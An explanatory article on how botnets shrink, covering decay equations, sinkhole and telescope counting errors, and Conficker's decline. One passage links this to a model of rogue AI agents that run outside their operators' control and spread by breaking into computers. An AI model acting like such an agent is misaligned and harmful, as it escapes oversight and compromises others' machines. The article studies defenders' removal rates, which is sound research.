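# How fast botnets shrink, and whether the measured rates can be used to model rogue AI agents

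## What does it mean for a botnet to shrink?

A botnet is a set of computers or other internet-connected devices that are infected with the same malware and can be controlled together remotely. Each infected machine is a bot. Its owner usually doesn't know about the infection, and the machine keeps doing its ordinary work. The botnet's operators send instructions through a command-and-control server, a server or domain that the bots contact at regular intervals. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, who study botnet defense, describe botnets as distributed computing infrastructure. Operators use them to flood websites with traffic until they fail, send spam, fake clicks on advertisements and support ransomware attacks. A large botnet may contain millions of machines.

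Botnets shrink as defenders take over their servers and owners repair or discard infected machines. Researchers who track them publish counts that fall over weeks or years. Estimating a removal rate from these counts takes care, because "the botnet shrank" can refer to several different events.

### Losing control, cleaning machines, falling totals

Suppose a piece of malware called Magpie has infected 10,000 home computers. Once a day, each computer looks up the same domain name, connects to the server behind it and downloads any new orders. Infected computers also automatically scan the internet for others with the same unpatched flaw and copy Magpie onto those they find.

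One Monday a court hands the domain to a group of defenders. They point it at a sinkhole, a server they run that logs every connection and sends no commands. By Tuesday the operators have lost control of Magpie, but there are still 10,000 infected computers.

On Wednesday one owner installs the missing security update and runs a removal tool, so her computer is clean. This is a different event from Monday's, and the total may not fall, because another Magpie machine may have infected somebody's laptop in the same hour. The total falls only when infections end faster than new ones begin.

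An operator's loss of control over a machine, the cleaning of that machine and a fall in the botnet's total can happen months apart, or one can happen without the others. Reports often treat them as the same event. In December 2024 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) set up a sinkhole for BadBox, malware that came preinstalled on cheap Android devices such as digital picture frames and media players. The title of heise online's *BSI paralyzes communication of 30,000 BadBox drones* correctly describes the operation as a cut in communication. ThaiCERT's *Germany Halts the Spread of BADBOX Malware on Over 30,000 Devices* (2024) describes the same action, but its title presents it as an end to the spread. The BSI was more careful in its announcement, reproduced in *Germany blocks BadBox malware loaded on 30,000 Android devices*. It saw no acute danger for the devices "as long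 as the BSI maintains the sinkholing measure", a condition that would be unnecessary if the malware had been removed.

A sinkholed bot is still infected, and its operators may get it back. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that attackers find ways to reconnect with some regularity, then update the malware and move the machines out of the sinkhole. Strangers can also take control of the bots. In September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the security firm Sekoia took over an abandoned control address of PlugX, a spying tool with a variant that spreads on USB flash drives. The takeover cost seven dollars, so almost anyone could have done it, and their server was soon receiving about a thousand requests a second (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). Sekoia and national authorities later led a separate campaign to disinfect machines in several countries,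 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

### The balance equation

A little algebra keeps these events apart. Let N be the number of bots at time t. Let b be the number of new infections per bot per day, and let h be the removal rate, the chance per day that one existing infection ends for whatever reason: a virus scan, a reinstalled operating system, a computer that goes to the dump. The population gains bN infections a day and loses hN, so

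dN/dt = (b − h)N.

Ecologists use the same equation for animals, with births and deaths in place of infections and removals. Computer security researchers have long used the idea too. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, gave each infected PC a daily probability of passing its virus on, which they called the birth rate, and a daily probability of having the virus discovered and removed, which they called the death rate. A cleaned machine could be infected again. If the birth rate exceeds the death rate, the virus can spread, though it may still die out early by chance. If the death rate is higher, the virus will eventually die out.

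With constant rates the equation has the solution

N(t) = N(0) · e^((b − h)t),

which is exponential growth when b is larger than h and exponential decay when h is larger. The difference h − b is the net decay rate. It measures how fast the whole infected population falls after new infections have made up for some of the losses.

One of this formula's two assumptions is that the rates stay constant, but b seldom does. As a worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines it has already infected, so each bot produces fewer new infections. White and colleagues simulated a network of 100 machines in which the birth rate was five times the death rate, and the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. If every machine contacts every other equally often, the number levels off when only one contact in five reaches a clean machine, which happens when about 80 of the 100 are infected.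 By then b has fallen to equal h, so the number of infected machines stays the same even though infections keep beginning and ending.

The other assumption is that new infections are proportional to the number of existing bots. *Exponential growth and decay*, a chapter of an ecology course text, derives the equation for a closed population, one that no individual enters from outside. Magpie fits that description well enough. BadBox does not, because its new bots come from a factory and are sold through shops, so their number depends on sales. Dividing new infections by existing bots still gives a value for b, but nothing keeps that value constant as N changes.

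### Two half-lives

The half-life of a shrinking population is the time T in which N falls by half. Setting N(T) equal to N(0)/2 in the solution gives

1/2 = e^(−(h − b)T),

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / (h − b),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If Magpie's total falls at a rate of 0.01 a day, it halves in about 69 days.

A researcher can also follow a fixed group of infections. She marks the 10,000 Magpie infections present on Monday and ignores every later one. If an owner cleans a marked computer and Magpie gets back onto it a week later, the marked infection has ended and the new one stays out of the tally. Nothing can join the group, so the term with b disappears. The number still infected obeys dn/dt = −hn, and the group halves in

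T = ln 2 / h.

Again assuming a constant h, the average infection lasts 1/h. Publications may call either half-life simply "the half-life of the botnet", but the two are equal only when b is zero.

Decay compounds, so multiplying a daily rate by 365 doesn't give the percentage decline over a year. At a decay rate of 0.01 a day, the fraction of a botnet left after a year is e^(−3.65), or about 2.6%, so the decline is about 97%.

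### What a falling total leaves open

Suppose the defenders have only their sinkhole's daily total, which falls at a rate of 0.01 a day. They can calculate h − b but not h or b separately, because any pair of rates with that difference would produce the same curve. Here are three such pairs for Magpie, with the daily flows when it has 10,000 bots.

| | b per day | h per day | New infections per day | Removals per day | Total halves in | Followed group halves in |
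|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cleanup, no new infections | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 69 days | 69 days |
| Faster cleanup, steady reinfection | 0.09 | 0.10 | 900 | 1,000 | 69 days | 7 days |
| Very fast cleanup, heavy reinfection | 0.49 | 0.50 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 69 days | 1.4 days |

The total declines at the same slow rate in every row, so it doesn't show how long infections last. A typical infection lasts for months when cleanup is slow, but only a day or two when cleanup is very fast and the malware keeps coming back.

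The effect of a remedy therefore depends on b and h. A patch that stops all new infections changes nothing in the top row, where there were none, but with h at 0.10 it makes the total halve every week instead of every 69 days. Doubling the removal rate shortens the half-life of the total from 69 days to 35 under slow cleanup, and from 69 days to about six when b is 0.09 and h rises from 0.10 to 0.20. If b instead rises from 0.09 to 0.11 while h stays at 0.10, Magpie stops shrinking and grows at a rate of 0.01 a day.

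A net decay rate gives a lower bound on the removal rate. Since b cannot be negative, h must be at least as large as h − b. Magpie's removal rate is therefore at least 0.01 a day. Researchers cannot narrow this further from the total alone. They need a way to follow individual infections, or separate evidence on how many new ones there are.

Fitting a more elaborate model to the same totals does not solve this problem. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on years of sinkhole counts and found that, for some countries, different combinations of parameters fitted the data equally well. They considered this acceptable for predicting an outbreak but thought it ruled out comparing the parameters between countries. They settled on a descriptive curve with a single decay rate, which is a sensible choice, but that rate is still the net effect of bots being lost and new machines being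 infected.

### Why a sinkhole does not stop the spread

If sinkholing set b to zero, every later fall in the total would measure h directly. Sinkholing comes close to doing this for some botnets. For example, if Magpie's computers scanned for new victims only when the server ordered them to, they would stop scanning once the orders stopped.

Magpie, as described, can spread without orders because each bot runs the code that finds and infects other computers even if the command-and-control server doesn't respond. Real worms work the same way. Conficker, a Windows worm, kept growing until about the end of 2010, even though defenders had sinkholed it in early 2009. The flash-drive variant of PlugX checks every 30 seconds for a connected USB drive to infect, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. Six months after Sekoia began sinkholing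 PlugX, between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses still connected each day, and the firm estimated that the worm was spreading at an average of 20,000 infections a day.

Taken at face value, those figures give a b of about 0.2 a day. If the daily total was roughly level over the period, h must also have been about 0.2, and the average infection lasted only five days. That would be remarkably fast cleanup for a worm its makers had abandoned. Many of the 20,000 may instead have been old infections on new addresses, because Sekoia could identify a machine only by its address. SecurityWeek mentions this problem. When the total is level, an error in the rate of new infections produces an equal error in the estimated removal rate.

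A sinkhole can raise h indirectly. Its log lists infected connections, and Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes notifying victims as one purpose of such an operation. But two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated notices, while others were reinfected soon after cleanup. PlugX can also reinfect cleaned computers through flash drives. Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from their server could make the malware delete itself from a computer but would leave the owner's flash drive infected. If the owner then opens the drive and clicks the disguised shortcut, the computer becomes a bot again. The deletion command therefore raises h but leaves the drives as a source of b.

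### Survival curves

Researchers who follow a group of infections usually show what happens to it with a survival curve. The horizontal axis is the time since they began to follow the infections, and the vertical axis is the share of infections that have not yet ended. The curve starts at 100% and can only go down.

If the removal rate h is constant, the share surviving to time t is S(t) = e^(−ht). With h at 0.10 a day, about half of the group remains after seven days, a quarter after 14 and an eighth after 21. On an ordinary scale, the curve drops steeply and then flattens. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so each halving covers the same height. Each halving also takes the same seven days, so the points lie on a straight line. Taking the natural logarithm gives ln S(t) = −ht, so the line's slope is −h and readers can get the removal rate from the chart.

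A constant h means that an infection that has lasted a year is as likely to end tomorrow as one that began this morning. This is doubtful for real machines. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 Magpie computers belong to people who install updates, with a removal rate of 0.2 a day, and the other 1,000 are forgotten in back offices, with a rate of 0.005 a day. Half of the whole group is clean after four days. After 30 days about 880 infections remain, nearly all in the back offices, and those take another 139 days to halve. On the logarithmic chart, the line falls steeply at first and then becomes almost flat. No single removal rate describes this group, and a researcher who used the four-day half-life would greatly underestimate how long the last thousand infections would last.

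A bend of that kind is evidence that the machines differ, or that infections become harder to remove with age. A straight line is weaker evidence that h is constant when the chart shows a botnet's total instead of a group of machines followed over time, because the slope is then −(h − b) and a straight line means only that the difference has held steady.

### The use of a removal rate

The same balance of gains and losses now appears in work on rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that run without the authorisation, and outside the control, of the people responsible for them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of these agents that grows by breaking into computers and shrinks as defenders find agents and shut them down. The model assumes that a constant fraction of the population is lost in each interval, but the paper gives no measured value for that fraction.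 Botnets are an obvious place to look for one, since they also consist of unwanted software on other people's machines. The model would need the removal rate h, because a botnet's net decay rate is reduced by new infections and would therefore understate how fast machines were removed. Can the values of h measured in botnets be used in models of rogue AI agents?

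## How do researchers count infected machines, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Removal rates depend on counts of infected machines, which researchers almost never get to examine directly. They estimate the counts from the traffic that malware sends. Often they can tell machines apart in this traffic only by internet address, but a machine's address may change overnight, and a whole office may share one address. The resulting errors can make a botnet look several times too large without affecting its measured rate of decline, or leave the size roughly right but make the rate wrong.

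### Sinkholes

When a Magpie computer connects to the defenders' sinkhole, the server records the time and the address the connection came from. In 2015 a subscriber to the Conficker sinkhole feed could collect a million of these records in about five minutes, according to DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (2015). False alarms are rare because hardly anyone else has a reason to contact a domain that only the malware uses.

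The log leaves out machines that are switched off, machines behind a firewall that blocks the connection, and bots that reach a different server. Torpig, which stole passwords from Windows computers, gave its bots a list of domains, and each bot tried them in order until a server sent a valid reply. A defender who controlled only the second domain would have logged only the bots that got no valid reply from the first.

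### Network telescopes

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to send anything there, so most of what arrives is misdirected or comes from programs that scan the internet at random. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, used a telescope of 4.7 million addresses to follow Mirai. This malware infected cameras, video recorders and routers, at first by trying common default passwords.

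IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, so about one random probe in 900 reaches this telescope. A bot that sends five probes a second reaches it every three minutes on average. Antonakakis and colleagues counted a bot as active if it seemed to scan at least that fast, and dropped it after 20 minutes of silence. A bot scanning at the threshold speed would rarely be dropped by chance while still scanning. A bot that sent one probe every ten seconds would reach the telescope only about once every two and a half hours, so their count would leave it out.

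Telescopes can't count infections by malware that doesn't scan the internet. The flash-drive variant of PlugX could infect every computer in an office without sending a telescope any packets. Even for a worm that scans, a telescope's coverage depends on details of the worm's code. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) reports that Conficker's scans reached only a quarter of the telescope's addresses. The likely cause was a bug in the worm's random number generator, which never changed two of the 32 bits in the addresses it produced.

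Aben also had trouble deciding which scans came from Conficker. The worm scanned for a Windows service that other programs were scanning for too, and before the outbreak the telescope had already recorded 1,000 to 2,000 sources of such scans per hour. He tried to filter out the other scans using the worm's known behavior, such as how often it repeated an unanswered probe. The filter removed 80% of the scanning, which he could not reconcile with the huge jump in scanning on the day the worm appeared.

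### The Mirai fingerprint

Mirai's programmers accidentally made infected machines much easier to count. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which a connection opens with a packet carrying a 32-bit sequence number. This number is normally random, and the reply contains the same number plus one. Mirai used the destination address, which is also 32 bits long, as the sequence number. A bot could then send probes at high speed without keeping a list of them, because it only had to compare the number in each reply with the sender's address.

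About one in 4.3 billion unrelated packets would have this property by chance. The telescope received some 370 billion packets in seven months, so Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 accidental matches, but they found 116.2 billion matches in total. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had sent packets with this property, and one belonged to a security firm that regularly scans the internet.

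The fingerprint identifies Mirai's scanning code but not who is running it. After someone published the source code in September 2016, rival operators built their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. A telescope counts all these botnets together. If one botnet takes over a camera from another, the total stays the same, although one infection has ended and another has begun. If an operator rewrote the scanner so that it no longer produced the fingerprint, those bots would disappear from the total while the devices were still infected.

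### Honeypots, scans, crawls and provider records

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable device and records whoever tries to break in. Antonakakis and colleagues set up honeypots that looked like cheap household electronics and kept the programs that attackers tried to install. They collected 151 different files, 141 of them versions of Mirai. Captured files are strong evidence of what attackers are spreading, but few attackers reach a honeypot with only a handful of addresses. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* compared instruments within the network of one European internet provider. A telescope of about 300,000 addresses recorded around 150 infected addresses a day. Honeypots on 738 addresses recorded about a tenth as many, as did the daily reports of Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects data on compromised machines.

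In an internet-wide scan, the researcher's computer tries to connect to every IPv4 address and records which services answer and what they reveal about the device. Scans are a good way to find vulnerable cameras of a certain model, but an answer doesn't show whether the camera is infected. Mirai also shut down some of the services that scanners look for. Antonakakis and colleagues used scans that often took more than 24 hours, long enough for an infected device to change its address and a clean one to take it over. They therefore accepted a scan result only if the same address had shown Mirai activity within 20 minutes. They used the results to estimate the mix of device types, not the total number of infected devices.

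Crawling suits peer-to-peer botnets, in which bots pass instructions to one another without a central server. The researcher runs a crawler, a program that poses as a bot and requests a known bot's list of neighbours' addresses. It then requests the neighbours' lists, and continues until no new addresses appear. Many home routers block incoming connections, so the crawler cannot contact the bots behind them. The lists may also include machines that have since gone offline.

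Some peer-to-peer bots, including Mozi's, supply an identifier that is better for counting than an IP address. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, mentions Hajime, whose bots create a new cryptographic key each time they restart. A crawler can use the keys to tell apart two Hajime bots at one address, but it will count a restarted device as a new one.

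Internet providers can count how often their customers look up a botnet's control domain. Antonakakis and colleagues used one large American provider's records to compare rival Mirai botnets, the biggest of which reached 61,440 lookups in a day. They treated the figures only as a hint of relative size, because a single device can make many lookups and one American provider's customers are a poor sample of a botnet concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia. Antivirus companies count detections on their own customers' machines, which are also not a fair sample. Conficker disabled popular antivirus products, so an infected computer could drop out of a company's statistics.

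### One machine, many addresses

Counting IP addresses would have greatly overstated the size of the Torpig botnet. In January 2009 researchers in Santa Barbara registered domains that the bots were due to contact, and received the botnet's traffic for ten days, until its operators changed the domains. According to a presentation by UC Santa Barbara (2013), the bots called in every 20 minutes with an identifier derived from the hard disk. In 2,079 cases the same identifier arrived with conflicting details, such as two versions of Windows, so the team combined it with four other fields that the bots sent. They counted 182,914 machines. Their log contained about 1.2 million IP addresses, or between six and seven for each machine.

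The main cause was address churn. Many providers lend a customer an address for a limited time and then assign another, so one infected computer appears under more addresses the longer researchers count. Böck and colleagues report that a count of Torpig's addresses was too high by 36.5% over one day and by more than 500% over ten days, so no single correction factor works for both periods.

How often providers change their customers' addresses also differs between countries. Asghari and colleagues found that during a week in February 2011, Conficker addresses accumulated much faster in Germany than in the Netherlands. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. A weekly count would have overstated German infections relative to Dutch ones, so the researchers compared countries by the average number of addresses per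 hour.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error. An office, or a provider short of addresses, can connect many computers through one public address, and the log then shows only that address. Asghari and colleagues compared subscriber numbers with the supply of addresses and excluded India because sharing by providers was so common there. DomainTools noticed Conficker addresses with unusually many connections, which probably served large networks with many infected machines. The DomainTools article nevertheless reports over 700,000 infected addresses and then refers to 700,000 infected computers, treating the two counts as equal.

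Machines that are switched off cause a different problem, because a short count misses them. Aben's hourly counts of Conficker rose and fell every day, peaking in the early afternoon, Greenwich time. A longer count includes more of these machines but also more churn. No single hour works well for counting a worldwide botnet, because bot numbers peak at different times in different countries.

Researchers can mistake each other's machines for bots. The Torpig team removed 40 apparent bots that ran in simulated computers of the kind analysts use, and another 74 that sent requests no real bot would send. The correction was trivial in a total of 182,914, but it can matter more in a peer-to-peer network, where anyone's program can join and pretend to be a bot.

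### Why published sizes disagree

Even accurate counts of the same botnet can disagree, because researchers define its size differently. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues argued in 2007 that "botnet size" was poorly defined and that different ways of counting gave widely different results for the same botnets. They distinguished the footprint, the number of machines infected at any time so far, from the live population, the number connected at the same moment. Suppose the Magpie botnet stays at 10,000 bots, but each day 1,000 infections end and 1,000 begin on computers it has never infected before. After 30 days, its live population is still 10,000, but its footprint is 40,000. Because a footprint can never fall, it can't be used to measure decline.

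In the largest count of Mirai, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded its fingerprint from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices. Some of the addresses came from new infections and others from old bots that had changed address. The addresses alone do not show how many there were of each.

About half of the botnets that Rajab and colleagues studied published no membership data. For these, the team queried the servers that translate domain names into addresses to check whether anyone had recently looked up a botnet's control domain. A positive result means that at least one bot uses that server, but there could be a thousand. Monrose (2007), a member of the team, described a wide gap between sizes estimated this way and direct counts of infected machines, and considered converting one to the other an open problem.

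Two instruments can also record different addresses on the same day. On 25 January 2009, a Conficker sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses and Aben's telescope recorded 1.27 million that were scanning for the Windows flaw, but only 580,722 addresses appeared in both. Some of the scanning came from other programs, and some sinkhole entries may not have come from Conficker. Filters could also have blocked a bot's path to one instrument but not the other, and a bot that reached the sinkhole through a proxy server would have appeared there under the proxy's address.

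The overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many infected addresses both instruments missed. The telescope recorded 38% of the addresses in the sinkhole log. If it also recorded 38% of all infected addresses, there were about 3.3 million, more than twice the sinkhole's total. This estimate relies on two unsafe assumptions, that every address in the telescope data belonged to a bot and that a bot's chance of reaching one instrument did not depend on whether it reached the other. Aben concluded more cautiously that the number of infected machines invisible to both could be significant.

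Researchers disagreed about both the size of Flashback, a botnet of infected Macs, and how much it had shrunk. Estimates for a single day ranged from just over half a million bots to a million, according to Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements*. One security firm later reported a drop to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000 bots contacting the control servers. Two sinkholes on different domains could produce such a gap. If bots stop at the first server that answers, a change in the order in which they try the domains can keep them from reaching one sinkhole while they still reach the other. A researcher who had only the log from the sinkhole they no longer reached would conclude that almost every infected Mac had been cleaned.

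Large botnet counts attract money and headlines. eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* reported that in March 2011 the European Union's network security agency examined published botnet sizes and called them inaccurate, partly because there were strong incentives to exaggerate.

### Converting addresses into machines

Böck and colleagues (2023) examined 14 papers that had estimated botnet sizes since 2004. Most counted the addresses that appeared in a fixed period, usually 24 hours, although many providers reassign addresses faster than that. A few used the largest number of addresses active at once. This avoids counting a computer twice when its address changes, but the result is too low if the instrument misses part of the botnet.

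Their own method, CARDCount, uses separate measurements of how long each provider's customers keep an address. These come from small probes that volunteers around the world run for network research. Suppose a provider assigns each address for d days and the researcher observes for T days. An assignment overlaps with the observation period if it begins at any time from d days before the start until the end, a range of d + T days. Averaged over all these starting times, the overlap is

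O = dT / (d + T).

A machine that is present for all T days therefore uses T/O addresses, which simplifies to (d + T)/d. With daily reassignment and a week of observation, this gives (1 + 7)/1 = 8 addresses per machine. The result is eight instead of seven because the week usually begins and ends in the middle of an assignment. If the log contains 8,000 addresses from this provider, the estimate is 1,000 machines.

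Real providers are less regular. Deutsche Telekom assigned two-thirds of its addresses for 24 hours, but Bell Canada had no recognisable schedule. CARDCount calculates d/(d + T) for each assignment length in a sample from the provider, multiplies the average by the number of addresses, and adds up the results for all providers. Böck and colleagues estimate that, over 28 days, it was 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier methods for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai.

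The formula gives little weight to short infections. With daily address reassignment, it expects each machine to use 29 addresses over 28 days. A camera infected for only one of those days might use two, so it adds only about 0.07 to the estimate. CARDCount comes close to the average number of bots present during the period, which is the N of the balance equation. It does not measure how many machines were infected at some point or how long any of them stayed infected.

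### Which errors distort the rate of decline

Let C be the number of addresses in the log, N the true number of bots, and c the average number of logged addresses per bot, so that C = cN. The factor c combines all the errors in the estimated size of the botnet. If a sinkhole reaches 60% of the bots and logs an average of 1.5 addresses for each of them, c is 0.9. The count is then only 10% too low, because two large errors nearly cancel.

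Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln c + ln N.

On a logarithmic chart, the slope of the logged total is therefore the slope of N plus the slope of c. If c is constant, its slope is zero and the measured rate of decline is correct, even if the estimated size is wrong. A sinkhole that always logs a tenth of the bots will show the same half-life as one that logs them all. Asghari and colleagues relied on this when they compared cleanup rates using counts they knew were too low.

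If the sinkhole's coverage, c, changes over time, the measured rate of shrinkage includes that change. For example, if a botnet stays at 200,000 machines while coverage starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the count starts at 100,000 and falls by 10% a year, even though the botnet isn't shrinking.

| Year | Infected machines | Share logged | Logged total |
|---|---|---|---|
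| 0 | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 45% | 90,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 40.5% | 81,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 29.5% | 59,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 17.4% | 34,900 |

In the log, the botnet appears to shrink with a half-life of 6.6 years, even though there has been no net cleanup. The points lie on a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a good fit to exponential decay does not rule out this error.

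This drift in coverage distorts measurements of a slow decline over many years, such as Conficker's, much more than measurements of a quick collapse. If a botnet truly shrinks by 20% a year, the same loss of coverage makes the decline look like 28%, and the measured decay rate is almost 50% too high. For Magpie, whose decay rate is 0.01 a day, the error is only about 3%.

The decline can look faster or slower than it is. It looks too fast if providers start letting customers keep their addresses for longer, since each bot then uses fewer of them, or if providers move customers behind shared addresses. It looks too slow if providers start reassigning addresses more often, or if newly sinkholed domains add bots that the log used to miss.

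Conficker's count in China fell abruptly near the end of 2010, and Asghari and colleagues suspected that the cause was a sudden adoption of IPv6, a newer type of address that the sinkhole couldn't observe. In Malaysia the count dropped and fluctuated for months. They thought nationwide filtering was the most likely explanation and excluded Malaysia. They also removed brief dips in the worldwide count, mostly from sinkhole breakdowns, by comparing each week's value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarding the tenth of values that deviated most. This method can correct for a sinkhole that fails and recovers, but it can't detect a gradual loss of coverage, because the median falls too.

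When computers share addresses, c can change even if no provider alters anything. Suppose ten infected computers in an office use one public address. The address stays in the log until all ten are clean. If each has a 50% chance of being clean by a certain date, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. Across many such offices, half the infections would be gone by that date, but 99.9% of the addresses would still be in the log. The address count would barely fall at first, and would catch up with the fall in infections only when most offices were down to their last infected computer.

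### Sinkholes that lapse

A sinkhole records infections only while someone keeps it running. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues used six years of archived domain records to reconstruct the histories of more than 600,000 seized domains. They found that registrars, the companies that sell domain names, rarely kept a domain in their own sinkholes for more than a year. Of the domains that authorities and companies had seized in the last ten months of the study, 14% were already available to buy again. Anyone who bought one could receive traffic from any bots still contacting it.

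Conficker's sinkholes had a lapse of this kind. A seized domain's record usually names another server, called a name server, which directs visitors to the sinkhole. The Conficker Working Group, the coalition that had seized the worm's domains, ran three name servers whose own domain names expired in February 2011. About 212,000 Conficker domains had depended on them. The group moved some to new name servers and others expired, but 88,392 still pointed to the old ones when a stranger registered the first of the three names that May. In July 2018, 29,677 still did, and Alowaisheq and colleagues reported them to the registry responsible.

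Conficker's count had peaked around the end of 2010, so the lapse came just as the decline was starting, within the period that Asghari and colleagues analysed. They treated gaps in the sinkhole data as noise that did not consistently raise or lower the counts. That is reasonable for an outage of a few hours, but less obviously so for domains that never came back.

The damage may have been limited. Early versions of Conficker tried 250 domains a day, so a bot that missed one sinkhole could still reach another. A large, sudden loss should also have left a visible step in the curves, which were mostly smooth outside China, but a gradual loss would not have. Alowaisheq and colleagues tracked domains, not bots, so the number of machines that dropped out of the log is unknown.

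### When a bot disappears from the log

A total can still be useful if its error is constant. Records of individual infections are easier to get wrong, because the researcher has to decide when each infection ended, usually knowing only that the machine has stopped appearing in the data.

Torpig is the most extreme example of lost visibility looking like recovery. On 4 February 2009 its operators updated the bots to contact new domains, and the Santa Barbara team lost sight of the botnet. The owners of the infected machines had done nothing and the operators were back in control, but judging by the log alone, more than 180,000 machines had recovered at about the same time.

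Single machines drop out of the counts for more ordinary reasons. Their owners may go on holiday or change internet providers, a firewall may begin to block the malware's traffic, or a rival program may take over the device. Çetin and colleagues worked with a provider that put infected customers in a walled garden, a quarantine network with access to only a few websites. Customers in quarantine did not appear in the infection data, whether or not their devices were clean.

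Address churn is the most serious problem for anyone who follows infections by address, because each change of address looks like the end of one infection and the start of another. Constant churn cancels out of a total, but it does not cancel out of infection lifetimes measured this way. If the true removal rate is 0.01 a day and a customer's address has a 0.1 chance of changing each day, addresses disappear at a combined rate of about 0.11 a day, and the average infection seems to last nine days instead of 100. Çetin and colleagues avoided this error because the provider's records linked addresses to customers.

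An infected machine can also escape notice by chance. If an instrument has a 10% chance of recording a bot on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of missing it for 14 days in a row is 0.9^14, or about 23%. If the daily chance is 50%, the chance of missing it for that long is less than one in 10,000. Two weeks without a sighting is therefore good evidence that a bot is gone if the instrument has high coverage, but weak evidence if the instrument is a small honeypot.

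Çetin and colleagues checked how often they had wrongly counted customers as clean because their infections stopped appearing in the data. They followed 220 customers with Mirai infections for 14 days using a telescope, honeypots and Shadowserver's reports, then watched the same sources for another 21 days. In those 21 days, 34 customers (15%) reappeared, and the researchers reclassified them as still infected at the end of the first 14 days. Some of their devices may have been clean for a while before catching Mirai again, and counting those as infected throughout makes removal look slower than it was.

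## How fast did Conficker shrink after its operators lost it?

Conficker's operators lost control of most of their botnet in early 2009 and later abandoned it, but the infected computers kept contacting the sinkhole for years. The logs of those contacts are an unusually good record of how a large botnet shrinks when nobody is running it.

### An abandoned worm

On 23 October 2008, about a month before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. The flaw was in a Windows service that accepts connections from other computers, so an unpatched machine with no firewall could catch the worm just by being online. In the weeks before the outbreak, Aben's network telescope recorded at most 3,222 addresses an hour scanning for that service. By early evening Greenwich time on 21 November, the hourly count had passed 114,000.

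About a third of all computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker's operators had already released a version on 29 December 2008 that also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords.

Each bot looked for orders at 250 new domains a day. The operators could reach the botnet by registering just one of them, so defenders had to block all 250. In late January, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. They mostly succeeded, but small mistakes on two occasions in March let the operators move part of the botnet to a new version. This version generated a list of 50,000 possible domains a day and could also pass updates directly from bot to bot. On 9 April these bots installed a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100 each. In 2011 police in several countries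 arrested people connected with the fraud.

Asghari and colleagues chose Conficker because little besides cleanup was changing its size. A typical botnet's count also depends on its operators, who may raise it by starting a new campaign or lower it by moving bots to another server. Conficker's operators no longer did either, and all the patches were out by early 2009. The sinkhole also logged most of the botnet every day, with few false positives, for almost six years, while many of the sinkholes used in research had run for only a few weeks.

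### Turning the logs into curves

The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014 and contained 223 million different addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013. These counts are far higher than the number of infected machines because the machines' addresses changed over time, so Asghari and colleagues worked with hourly averages.

The researchers started with the 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, plus seven other members of the European Union and 23 countries with many infected computers. They dropped India and Malaysia, whose counts were unreliable, which left 62 countries. After discarding brief dips in the counts, mostly caused by sinkhole breakdowns, they divided each country's count of infected computers by its number of broadband subscribers.

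The curves had similar shapes. Infections rose quickly, levelled off and then slowly declined. Most countries peaked around the end of 2010. No obvious event set off the decline. The patches had been available for well over a year, and the arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. Countries where it grew faster mostly peaked earlier, which fits this explanation.

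Conficker stopped growing because it ran out of new victims, but that does not fully explain why the number of infected computers then fell. If cleaned computers had remained vulnerable, Conficker could have reinfected them and kept the total level. A lasting decline required the number of vulnerable computers to fall too, as owners installed patches, bought newer versions of Windows or threw old machines away. Asghari and colleagues also suggest that company administrators may finally have got reinfection under control.

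### Why not an epidemic model?

The SIR model from epidemiology is the usual tool for a curve that rises and falls. It divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered members, who move between these groups at fixed rates. It fitted the Conficker data reasonably well, but Asghari and colleagues rejected it because they could not interpret its parameters reliably.

The basic SIR model assumes fixed rates, which is plausible for an outbreak that lasts a few weeks, like those in earlier studies of worms, but not for one that lasts six years. It also assumes that recovered computers stay immune, but some companies had serious trouble with Conficker coming back. A model that allows reinfection needs more parameters, which makes it more likely that several combinations of parameter values will fit the same counts equally well.

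They settled on a curve that describes the counts without explaining them. Before the peak, it uses logistic growth, which starts out exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), for t before t_P.

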